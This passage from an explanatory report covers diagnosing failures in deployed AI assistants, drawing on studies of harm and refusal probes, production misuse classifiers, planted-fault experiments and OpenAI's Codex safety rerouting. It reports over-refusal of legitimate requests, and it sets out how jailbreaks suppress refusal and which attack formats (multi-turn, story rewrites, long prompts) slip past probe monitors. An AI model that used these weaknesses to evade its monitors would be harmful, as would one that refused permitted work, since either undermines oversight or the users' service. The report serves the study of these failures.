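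Joad and colleagues also found that removing the safety direction largely eliminated refusals of unsafe requests, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. An operator could test a refusal by replaying the request with the direction removed. A refusal that persists would point towards inability, while one that disappears could have either cause. The test isn't ready for use because, on a pooled set of harmful prompts, removing one safety direction eliminated only 2% to 14% of refusals, compared with 70% to 87% for a direction averaged over all 11 types.

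### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse by looking for the two signals at different places in the prompt. These are the last token of the user's request and the last token of the formatting that follows it and marks the start of the model's turn.

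The researchers studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. At the end of the request, harmful requests that a model would go on to answer had activations resembling those of harmful requests it refused. After the formatting tokens, they resembled harmless requests that it answered. The activations seemed to reflect harmfulness at the earlier position and the decision to refuse at the later one. Zhao and colleagues turned this into a harm score,

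harm score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful centre) − cos(h, harmless centre)]

where each centre is the average activation for that kind of request. A positive score means that the activation is closer to the harmful centre. The refusal score uses the same formula at the later position, with centres for refused and accepted requests.

To check that the harm direction wasn't just another refusal direction, they added a question after each request asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical way to start a refusal. Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good causal evidence that the two directions do different things.

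Together, the two scores suggest different faults:

| | Low refusal score | High refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Low harm score | If the request is harmful, unrecognised harm. If it is harmless, normal service | If the request is harmless, over-refusal despite reading it as harmless |
| High harm score | If the request is harmful, unrefused harm | If the request is harmful, a correct refusal. If it is harmless, over-refusal because the model misjudged it |

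The operator still has to know whether the request was harmful. If they do, the table keeps unrecognised harm separate, however one classifies it, and suggests a repair. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests hidden in codes, notes that refusal rates can't show whether a model needs more safety data or a stronger link between recognising harm and refusing. The researchers tried to find out which it needs with a probe transferred from other prompts, but withdrew the result because the probe wasn't reliable enough.

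Jailbreaks can produce either fault. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, persuasive rewording sometimes gave a harmful request a negative harm score. Meaningless suffixes and elaborate templates more often suppressed the refusal score, and some of those requests kept a high harm score. Fine-tuning a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance made it accept harmful requests but hardly changed their harm scores, so this kind of tampering impairs refusal rather than recognition of harm.

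Later work mostly supports the separation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that the harm direction was only weakly similar to directions marking whether an attack succeeded, and described the two as "partially distinct". This is weaker support because the success directions may capture more than refusal.

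A distinct harm signal still has to be accurate for individual requests. Zhao and colleagues measured its accuracy on the two kinds of cases that matter most for diagnosis:

| Model | Harmful requests it answered, scored as harmful | Harmless requests it refused, scored as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

The score looks useful for diagnosing over-refusal, but the left column is harder to interpret. Qwen2 answered many harmful requests that got a low harm score. It may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it in a way the score missed. The accuracy figures can't show which explanation is right, because they measure how well the score matches whether a request is harmful, not whether the model detected the harm.

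### Reading the topic instead of the harm

A high harm score can also mislead. Poisoning requests mention drugs and lethal amounts, and a probe may respond to those words. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for malicious requests learned trigger words and instruction patterns, and that simple methods based on short word sequences performed comparably. The probes did poorly on data unlike their training examples.

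*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested this on five open models with pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. For instance, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. The probes were trained on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, where their AUC was at least 0.996. On the 70 main pairs, their AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. With new thresholds chosen on the matched pairs, the average error was still 23% to 33%.

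Schwarz worked alone, language models generated the pairs, and two of the five models were variants with altered refusal behaviour, so the exact rates may not generalise. Probes trained directly on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested, so the information was in the activations even though the broadly trained probes hadn't used it. But no probe can recover what the prompt leaves out, because the same question about a lethal dose produces the same activations whether a nurse or a poisoner types it.

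Some probes detect more than a prompt's wording. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly beat text classifiers on prompts where alarming words appeared in both the safe and unsafe groups. Their advantage shrank on prompts from other authors. At the default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and 38% to 68% after transfer to related models.

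Harmful requests in mild language create the opposite problem. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) examined Qwen3Guard, a separate model that acts as a filter. Among harmful requests that a model had answered after they were reworded to be less blunt, the filter flagged only 26%. Shifting its activations in the direction of bluntness raised this to 91% without any change to the text, while a random shift had almost no effect. The result comes from one filter and not from a probe on the answering model, but a harm probe with the same weakness would fail on the requests that most need a diagnosis.

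These errors can reverse a diagnosis. Suppose the hospital's assistant gives 100 harmful answers, having recognised the harm in 40 cases and missed it in 60. A probe for recognised harm flags 38 of the 40, but it also flags 42 of the 60 because it responds partly to words about poisons. The operator sees 80 flagged answers and concludes that the main problem is a failure to refuse after recognising harm, although the assistant missed the harm in most cases.

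A high AUC on a standard test set doesn't protect against this. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.1-8B had F1 scores (which penalise both misses and false alarms) of 99% on one benchmark but 83% and 84% on two others. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a monitor can have an AUC of 0.998 without identifying malicious content at all. The hospital's supplier should test its probe on matched medical requests, such as a question about a lethal dose from someone setting a safety limit and one from someone planning to exceed it.

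### Probes on production traffic

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both developed probes to block misuse. These probes are part of a filter, so their error rates measure how well they detect harmful traffic, but not how useful they are for explaining why a model complied.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier, and a weighted average of their scores decides the outcome. The team ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, while the full system flagged only 0.05%, which shows why a sensitive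 probe needs a second check. Neither figure is a false alarm rate, because the paper doesn't report how many of the escalated or flagged exchanges were harmful.

In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts against a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, around 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did. Its scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Methods like Hui and Walter's require two tests with independent errors, so a probe and an external classifier suit them better than two external classifiers do, though a lower correlation doesn't establish independence.

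Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports results that informed the probes now running in Gemini. The table compares a simple probe, the improved probe selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Error on test data | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
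|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity requests flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short attack in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens barely changes the average. The selected probe uses the highest score from any short stretch of text, which fixes that problem but not the others. An operator who knew only its error rate on short attacks would badly overestimate how well it handles conversations.

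A probe can also go out of date. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept probes and their thresholds fixed while the underlying model was updated. The false alarm rate often changed although AUC barely did, because an update can shift all the scores without changing their order. Checking AUC therefore missed most of the failures. Estimating the false alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of the damaging updates, so the supplier should repeat that check after every update. The check is still needed even though Zhao and colleagues found that harm scores survive fine-tuning, because they reported scores for harmful requests, not false alarms on harmless ones.

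### Who can take these measurements

Reading activations requires access to the running model. Developers have this access to their own models, and so does anyone who hosts an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded. A hospital that uses a model through an ordinary commercial service sees only text, so it can't calculate a harm score. But it can ask the supplier to record probe scores and share them when the hospital reports a bad answer.

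If the hospital runs an open model itself, computing power is a minor obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Zhao and colleagues calculated their centres from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. Collecting matched medical requests and getting experts to label them is harder. An ordinary log of questions and answers doesn't contain activations, so the hospital must also save the scores when each request arrives, or keep the exact model version and full prompt to recompute them.

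Even with full access to the model, probes on it can't detect faults outside it. If a filter discards a sound answer or the server cuts it short, the model's activations may look normal.

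## Experiments with planted faults

Probe scores and repeated requests can suggest why a system failed, but checking that diagnosis requires knowing the true cause. Real incidents seldom have a confirmed cause, and practitioners report that root causes are hard to isolate. The direct solution is to plant a known fault in a copy of the system and see whether the monitor identifies it.

For example, an engineer at the hospital might loosen the output filter at 9:00 without telling whoever runs the monitor. A monitor that reports only a rise in harmful answers has detected the fault without isolating it. *AgentTrace* (2026), a benchmark of 550 synthetic failures in teams of AI agents, confirms that each planted bug caused the error by removing the bug and checking that the error disappears.

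### Measuring how well a monitor detects faults

Gaikwad's draft for internet engineers proposes a vocabulary for tests with planted faults. The first version, from August 2026, is marked as work in progress and expires in February 2027. It contains no test procedures, and the companion document meant to supply them doesn't exist yet.

The draft describes experiments that test the monitor while holding the model constant. The tester plants a fault from one of four classes at a recorded time, introducing it all at once, gradually or on and off.

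| Fault class | What changes | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal shift | The share of requests declined | Nurses get more refusals |
| Groundedness degradation | The share of answers that the supplied documents don't support | Doses appear that aren't in the drug reference |
| Policy filter degradation | The share of answers that break policy and still reach the user | More poisoners get answers |
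| Version-scoped degradation | Any of these, in one model version only | Only the newest version refuses more |

Detection coverage is the share of planted faults that the monitor detects, and detection latency is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. Neither is very informative alone. If a tester plants 20 faults and the monitor detects only two, each after five minutes, its average latency is five minutes but its coverage is 10%. Coverage cannot be measured from production records, because they don't include faults that nobody noticed. Under the draft, testers should also report false alarms, since a monitor with a very low alarm threshold will detect faults quickly but also raise many false alarms.

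The draft's most useful idea for diagnosis is boundary masking, the share of a fault that disappears between where the tester plants it and where the monitor reads the traffic. Suppose the hospital's filter misses 10% of the model's harmful outputs and blocks 1% of its harmless ones. The tester then damages the model so that it produces three times as many harmful outputs.

| Share of requests | Before | After | Rise |
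|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Harmful answers that reach users | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4 points |
| Requests the filter blocks | 2.78% | 6.34% | 3.56 points |

A monitor placed after the filter measures a rise in harm of 0.4 points instead of 4, so the filter masks 90% of the rise (1 − 0.4/4). This equals the filter's catch rate, so a better filter would mask more of the model's fault.

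Masking also delays detection. A monitor before the filter needs about 370 drafts from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, assuming it judges them perfectly. A monitor after the filter needs about 3,900 answers from each period. If each monitor checks 500 a day, the first needs less than a day of new traffic and the second needs about eight days.

Because the draft defines faults by their indicators, not their causes, a monitor can score well on all these measures without isolating a fault's cause. If a tester raised refusals first by tightening the filter and then by retraining the model, a monitor that promptly reported the rise would get a perfect score both times. Even when several faults overlap, the draft only requires the alarm to identify the affected indicator. A test of isolation would have to plant both causes at the same size and score whether the monitor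 could tell them apart.

### Damaging a model and testing it twice

Measuring capability and safety separately might help tell the causes of failures apart. If planted damage to skills lowers the capability score and planted damage to safety training lowers the safety score, the two scores together could be used to identify the type of fault.

Developers already run something like this experiment when they compress a model by quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six small models with less compressed baselines. In ten versions, text quality stayed within about two points of the baseline or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. In the most extreme case, a version of Llama 3.2 1B, the quality score rose by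 8 points and refusals fell by 68. Two compressed versions of another model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost both quality and refusals.

Capability and safety can therefore change separately, but Kadadekar's quality scores are a poor measure of capability because they mostly reflect an answer's coherence and its similarity to a reference text. An assistant could lose its knowledge of newborn doses without scoring lower on either. The models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and AI judges graded safety, although using a second judge did not change the result in any of the ten cases.

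Compressing a model doesn't always make it refuse less. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes strengthened refusal, and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the evidence on compressing an already trained model inconclusive. An operator who knows only that a model was compressed can't predict whether it will refuse more or less.

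Looking inside the model didn't help Kadadekar much either. In every compressed version he examined, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's, even in versions that had largely stopped refusing. A supplier that checked only this direction would have passed all of them. The wording of the refusals was more informative. Models that refused less also started their refusals in more varied ways, and a score built from such features picked out all ten dangerous versions. But Kadadekar tuned the score on the same models, so it may do worse on others.

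*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) describes a fault that is harder to diagnose. A KV cache stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. The server can compress this cache without changing the model's weights. In tests on eleven models, safety behaviour broke down sharply once compression passed a certain point, which ranged from 6 bits per number in one model family to 2 bits in another. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, didn't reveal the breakdown.

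Suppose this happens at the hospital. The assistant still writes fluently but stops refusing to help poisoners, which looks like a failure of safety training. The supplier could spend weeks retraining the model, even though its weights are fine and changing one server setting would fix the problem.

### When lost skill looks like lost safety

Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) can confuse the two scores in the opposite direction. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on harmless data such as school maths and science questions. They measured the models' accuracy on the new task, the coherence of their text, and how often an AI judge, Llama Guard 3, marked their answers to 1,840 harmful questions as unsafe.

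Two of the tasks required answers of a single letter or word. After training on them, some models answered harmful questions in the same way. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a one-letter reply does not help anyone carry out a poisoning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard misclassified capability failures as safety failures.

The timing of the measurement also mattered. Safety generally got worse in the first two rounds of training and then improved. By the fifth and last round, the two largest models produced about as many harmful answers as they had at the start. Someone who tested only after the second round could have mistaken temporary damage for lasting damage.

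The table shows how far a pair of scores can narrow the cause when both have changed since an earlier version.

| Capability score | Refusals of harmful requests | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Skill gap, or a serving defect | Repeat the same requests |
| Steady | Fall | Damage to safety training, or a server setting | Run the same weights on a server with default settings |
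| Falls | Fall | General damage, or a judge that misreads nonsense | Read a sample of the answers |
| Falls | Rise | Over-refusal that also blocks the capability test | Count refusals in the capability test |

The second row is the most useful because, if capability really is steady, a general loss of skill can't explain the fall in refusals. These two results don't show whether the model has stopped recognising harm or stopped refusing it, since either would lower the refusal score. They also give no information about the filter unless the operator runs the tests both with and without it.

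### Do safety scores measure anything separate?

*Safetywashing* (2024) argued that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability. If so, a safety score adds little to a capability score, and a drop in the safety score may just mean that the model has become less capable overall.

The objection concerns comparisons between different models, but a monitor compares a model with its own earlier version. Tall people tend to weigh more than short people, but someone who loses weight doesn't get shorter. Similarly, more capable models may score higher on safety tests even if damage to one model changes its capability and safety scores independently.

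Kadadekar's results fit this distinction. He paired several quality measures with several safety measures and followed each of the 36 pairs as he compressed the models further. In every pair, the two scores rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others, which wouldn't happen if they measured the same thing. He tested only six small models and used rough quality measures, so his results can't refute the objection in general, and nobody has shown that the same holds for today's largest models. The MASK results described earlier, in which larger models were more accurate but no more honest, are another exception to the pattern.

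The objection still matters when choosing a safety test. A test that asks the assistant to spot a subtle drug interaction in a disguised poisoning request partly measures knowledge of pharmacology. It is better to pair a capability score with a safety test that uses blunt requests, which even a weak model understands, because a drop in the safety score is then harder to attribute to lost knowledge.

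### Finding the agent and the step

Many deployed systems consist of several agents, which are models that take actions and pass work to one another. At the hospital, one agent might look up the drug, a second calculate the dose and a third check it. When the dose is wrong, the operator wants to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could identify from the log which agent caused a failure and at which step. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Nobody planted these failures, so three experts labeled them by hand, which took about 84 hours. For each failure, they looked for the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

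The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at naming the step and was right 14.2% of the time, while random guessing would have averaged about 12%. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer and approached zero for the longest.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several, including Claude Opus 5, on part of Who&When. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from its logs, which record what each agent wrote but not what it received. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with complete records, and measured how much accuracy fell when they hid the inputs and the description of the system.

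| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025, best result for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Opus 5, short logs from automatically built teams | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, Opus 5, long logs from a hand-built team | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The two Opus 5 results are imprecise because the percentages imply test sets of only 63 and 28 cases. The 35.7% is therefore 10 out of 28, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 54%. TraceElephant's figures come from older models than Opus 5, so the table doesn't show that its failures are harder to diagnose. The last two TraceElephant rows are directly comparable, and they suggest that an operator should save what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Letting the diagnosing model rerun parts of the failed task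 raised step accuracy only a little further, to 33.3%.

Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on seven small open models as the models read the logs. The probes usually located the decisive step more often than the models did when asked. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe was right 47.6% of the time on the short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time, however it was asked. They conclude that the models contain information about the decisive step that is missing from their answers. That may be true, but the probes were trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, Who&When, and could have learned patterns in how its failures unfold that the model had no chance to learn from a prompt.

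### Who is to blame when a checker misses a mistake?

The accuracy figures also depend on what counts as the right answer. Suppose the calculating agent gets a dose wrong and the checking agent approves it. Correcting either step would have kept the wrong dose from reaching the nurse. Who&When attributes the failure to the earliest such step, the calculation. TraceElephant treats a mistake as recoverable while a later agent still has the job of catching it, so it attributes the failure to the check. A tool that named the calculation would therefore be scored as correct only under Who&When's rule.

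The same ambiguity affects harmful answers. When the poisoner gets instructions, the fault lies with the model under Who&When's rule and with the filter under TraceElephant's, although both need repair. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues against assigning each failure a single cause, and attributes earlier low scores largely to restrictive benchmark assumptions and less to the models' limits. It proposes accepting several expert views of each failure.

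That is a good reason not to take the scores on hand-labelled failures too literally, but it can't be the whole explanation. A planted fault has one known cause, and tools often fail to identify that cause too.

### Planting faults around the model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, planted ten kinds of fault in five multi-agent applications. The faults included broken tools, slow replies, corrupted data and a guardrail filter forced to approve a request. All the agents ran on the same model with random sampling switched off, so any difference from the fault-free run should come from the fault. The researchers removed every trace of the planting from the logs, then asked five language models to name the fault.

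The best of the five models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault first in 24.8% of the 250 faulty runs, compared with about 9% expected from random guessing. It named both the fault and its location correctly in 22%. Broken tools were easy to identify because the log contained an error message, and DeepSeek listed them among its top three guesses in 24 of 25 cases.

The bypassed guardrail was almost impossible for the models to identify. None listed it among its top three suspects in more than 1 of 25 cases, and they classified most runs as fault-free. A forged approval looks identical to a real one unless you know that the filter should have blocked the request. Showing the models a normal run of the same task helped with several other faults, but not with this one. The researchers explain that the filter also approves a harmless request in the normal run. A forged approval changes nothing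 on such a request, so part of this task may have been unsolvable.

For the hospital, this means that the operator needs an independent judgement of whether the request was harmful, as well as a log of the filter's verdicts, to find a filter miss.

Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Microservices*, planted faults in the machines that run a model. Their test system had four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model behind a gateway that passed requests to them. They overloaded a processor, leaked memory, delayed network traffic or halved the power limit of a graphics processor (GPU), always in one of three worker units. They repeated each fault 30 times and tested 24 root-cause methods on the data, including random guessing. Most of these methods come from work on ordinary web services.

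The table shows how often four of the methods named the right unit first, out of six candidates.

| Method | Processor overload | Memory leak | Network delay | GPU slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSigma | 100% | 70% | 93% | 17% |
| CIRCA | 40% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| MM-BARO | 13% | 77% | 33% | 10% |
| TraceRCA | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A method that always picked the same worker would score 33% in every column, since the researchers spread the faults evenly over the three workers. No method scored above 37% on the GPU slowdown. The slowdown made the model generate text more slowly, but the GPU's reported utilisation and memory use stayed the same, and the methods received no measurements of generation speed.

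Scheinert and colleagues examined six methods more closely, and five of them regularly misidentified the gateway as the faulty component. When a worker slows down, requests pile up at the gateway, so the symptom appears in a healthy component. An operator who relied on these methods would restart the gateway and leave the faulty worker running.

These conditions were also easier than those an operator usually faces. Each method received the exact time the fault began, so it did not have to detect the fault. All four faults affect speed or availability, and none changes the content of an answer, such as a digit in a dose, which is the kind of serving defect that looks most like a skill gap.

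### From planted faults to real ones

Planted faults may differ from real ones in ways that make the test too easy or irrelevant. For example, the planting method can leave traces that a detector could spot instead of the fault itself. *CatchBench* (2026) plants faults because labelled real failures of the kind it studies don't exist at scale. It checks whether a simple detector could succeed by spotting these traces, and some of its faults failed that check.

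Researchers who compared planted and real failures reached different conclusions about how similar they are. *Aegis* (2025) measured the difference in meaning between logs from different collections of failures. Its planted failures were about as far from a real collection (0.521) as two real collections were from each other (0.490). *DataTrace* (2026) compared the kinds of fault in agents that work with databases and found no overlap between its planted faults and ten real incidents. Almost all of the real incidents were logic mistakes that produced no error message.

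Both results can be true, because different faults can produce similar logs. The kind of fault matters more for isolation than how similar the logs look, so the *DataTrace* result is more worrying, although ten incidents is a very small sample. The models ranked in the same order on planted and real faults. A hospital could therefore use planted faults to choose between two monitors, but it shouldn't expect the one it chooses to be as accurate on real incidents.

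Scheinert and colleagues planted one fault at a time so that they could trace each symptom to its cause, but they acknowledge that real faults may coincide. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that live systems mix faults, vary in load and change over time. Two faults can also hide each other. Suppose an update makes the model refuse 3% more of the nurses' questions in the same week that the supplier loosens the filter and cuts its false alarms from 4% to 1%. The total number of refusals barely changes, so a monitor that had detected each change perfectly in separate tests might raise no alarm.

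Poor results therefore carry over to live systems better than good ones. A tool that can't identify a single fault in a stable test system is unlikely to succeed in a live one where three things change at once. Live operators do have the advantage of seeing many failures. In Who&When, the methods were often wrong about individual cases, but on the hand-built system they all correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures. That may be enough for an operator to decide what to repair first.

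The hospital can get more relevant evidence by planting faults in a copy of its own system. Most of the six faults are easy to imitate.

| Fault | How to plant it |
|---|---|
| Skill gap | Remove the newborn doses from the assistant's drug reference |
| Unrecognised harm | Disguise harmful requests until a separate test shows that the model rates them as harmless |
| Unrefused harm | Fine-tune the model on a few hundred examples of compliance |
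| Filter miss | Raise the score at which the filter blocks a draft |
| Filter false alarm | Lower that score |
| Serving defect | Cut off some answers or change digits in them |

Six faults make 15 pairs, so testing each fault alone and with every other one takes 21 set-ups. With 20 trials per set-up and 500 requests per trial, that comes to 210,000 requests, about two months of the hospital's normal traffic. Even then, a monitor that named a fault correctly in all 20 trials could be wrong up to about 14% of the time. It makes sense to start with the faults that are easiest to confuse and most serious to mix up, such as a filter false alarm and over-refusal, and to plant them so that they raise refusals by the same amount.

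## What service logs show about filters and rerouting

An engineer who loosens the filter in a copy of the hospital's system knows what caused any change that follows. In the live service, nobody knows the cause unless the software recorded it. The software's record of each request, called a service log, can include facts missing from the answer, such as which model wrote it. In February 2026, that fact explained why Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, seemed to some users to have got worse.

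### Codex in February 2026

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The cyber filter described earlier sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber skills. Legitimate developers could also trigger the rerouting, because testing your own software for weaknesses looks a lot like attacking it. Many of the checks applied to whole accounts rather than single requests, so a flagged developer could presumably lose the stronger model even for work unrelated to security.

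In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a developer reported that on 12 February Codex suddenly became much slower and had a "very different feeling". The developer turned on detailed logging and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the field that names the responding model. The developer later reported that the problem had come back even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

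From outside, this looked like a model that had lost some of its skill. But GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't changed. It simply wasn't receiving the requests.

Users without logs had little evidence of the cause. Slowness is a poor clue because heavy demand can also produce it. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor on launch day but didn't know whether load was the cause. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, another user who couldn't get the new model suspected a stuck default setting or an error in the system prompt, while someone who replied blamed OpenAI's identity checks.

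*Cyber Safety* doesn't report how many users OpenAI wrongly flagged. OpenAI wrote only that it expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic". That forecast covered correct flags as well as false alarms, and a share of traffic is a poor guide to the number of people affected if some accounts are much busier than others. A commenter in a thread posted by usefulposter claimed that a bug had wrongly flagged some users and that OpenAI had since fixed it, but the passage the commenter quoted from OpenAI describes the safeguards, not a bug.

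OpenAI added the notices after it had begun switching models. When it published *Cyber Safety*, only an early test version of its command-line tool told users about rerouting, and OpenAI promised that its other products would do so within days. *add(core): safety check downgrade warning* (Matin, 2026) added the warning to the tool's shared code on 16 February, four days after the developer found the switch in the log. The code compares the model the user requested with the one the server reports. If they differ, it displays one warning per turn, with directions for regaining access. OpenAI listed the change in the notes for version 0.102.0, along with a new feedback category for over-refusal.

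The warning then raised false alarms. According to GitClear's *Codex* (2026), a copy of the release notes for 18 February, OpenAI reduced them by taking the model's name from the response header instead of the response body. The reliability of a model name in a log therefore depends on where the software copied it from.

Even an accurate name doesn't show why the switch happened. *Feat: add model reroute notification*, another change to the Codex code, describes its notification as "generic" so that it can also cover switches made for reasons such as capacity planning. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) automatically rerouted its customers' GPT-5.3-Codex traffic because the model's provider was returning errors. An operator who assumed that every switch was a safety measure would have looked for an overcautious filter when the cause was an outage.

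### What providers tell their customers

OpenAI now handles flagged traffic differently in different products. In its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, OpenAI may temporarily suspend a customer's access if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. Requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes this policy, which covers models that OpenAI rates as High or Critical for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber.

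This code is much more informative than an apology because it shows that the safety layer, not the model, stopped the request. It doesn't show whether the flag was justified. The request that returned the code may not even be the one that was flagged, since a suspension also stops harmless requests that come after it.

The suspension can also spread across users. Customers can attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user, to each request. If they do, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. If the hospital's supplier handled poisoning questions this way and the hospital sent no identifiers, one person planning a poisoning could cause every nurse to lose access. The log would then fill with errors on ordinary dosing questions, and an engineer who read only those entries would not find the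 reason for the block.

OpenAI describes a gentler procedure for some GPT-5.6 requests about cybersecurity and biology. An automated check delays the answer, which then either continues or is replaced by the message "This content can't be shown". If an account has recently made many risky-looking requests, the check may run on everything it sends to the larger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. The delayed answers still come from the same model, so they should be as good as before.

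Users who don't want to wait may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI says that this control never switches models silently, which fixes the main problem from February. But if the user's company saves only the final answers, it could still mistake Luna's errors for the stronger model's.

Anthropic also reroutes requests. As described earlier, the filter on Claude Fable 5 sent almost half of 500 health questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and cut off some answers partway, with a notice on the screen. In Anthropic's API, software can read the stop reason, a field that records why the model stopped writing. It normally shows that the answer was complete or had reached its maximum length. Since the Claude 4 models of May 2025, its value has been "refusal" when one of Anthropic's filters cuts off an answer. When the model itself declines, the refusal usually arrives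 as an ordinary finished answer. Developers can therefore use the field to tell a filter's block from over-refusal, which they often can't do from the text alone.

| Service | What happens to flagged traffic | What the customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, before the warning | GPT-5.2 answers | The model's name in detailed logs |
| Codex, from version 0.102.0 | GPT-5.2 answers | A warning in each affected turn |
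| OpenAI API, cyber models | Requests fail, possibly for days | The error code "cyber_policy" |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | A delay, then the answer or a block | A message, and sometimes the offer of a weaker model |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Opus 4.8 answers, or the answer stops | A notice on the screen |
| Anthropic API | The answer stops | The stop reason "refusal" |

These signals show which part of the system intervened, but they don't give the customer the filter's score. To check whether the intervention was right, someone competent to judge the request has to review the request itself.

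### Benchmark scores with fallback

Rerouting also complicates published test results. A score "with fallback" measures the main model, the filter and the fallback model together. Suppose the main model answers 90% of a test's questions correctly, the fallback model answers 70% correctly, and the flagged questions are no harder than the rest.

| How the test treats flagged questions | 10% flagged | 48.6% flagged |
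|---|---|---|
| Filter switched off | 90% | 90% |
| Fallback model answers them | 88% | 80% |
| They count as failures | 81% | 46% |

The second column uses the share of health questions that Fable 5 rerouted. If a filter update raised the flagged share from 10% to 48.6%, the score with fallback would drop by eight points even though neither model had changed.

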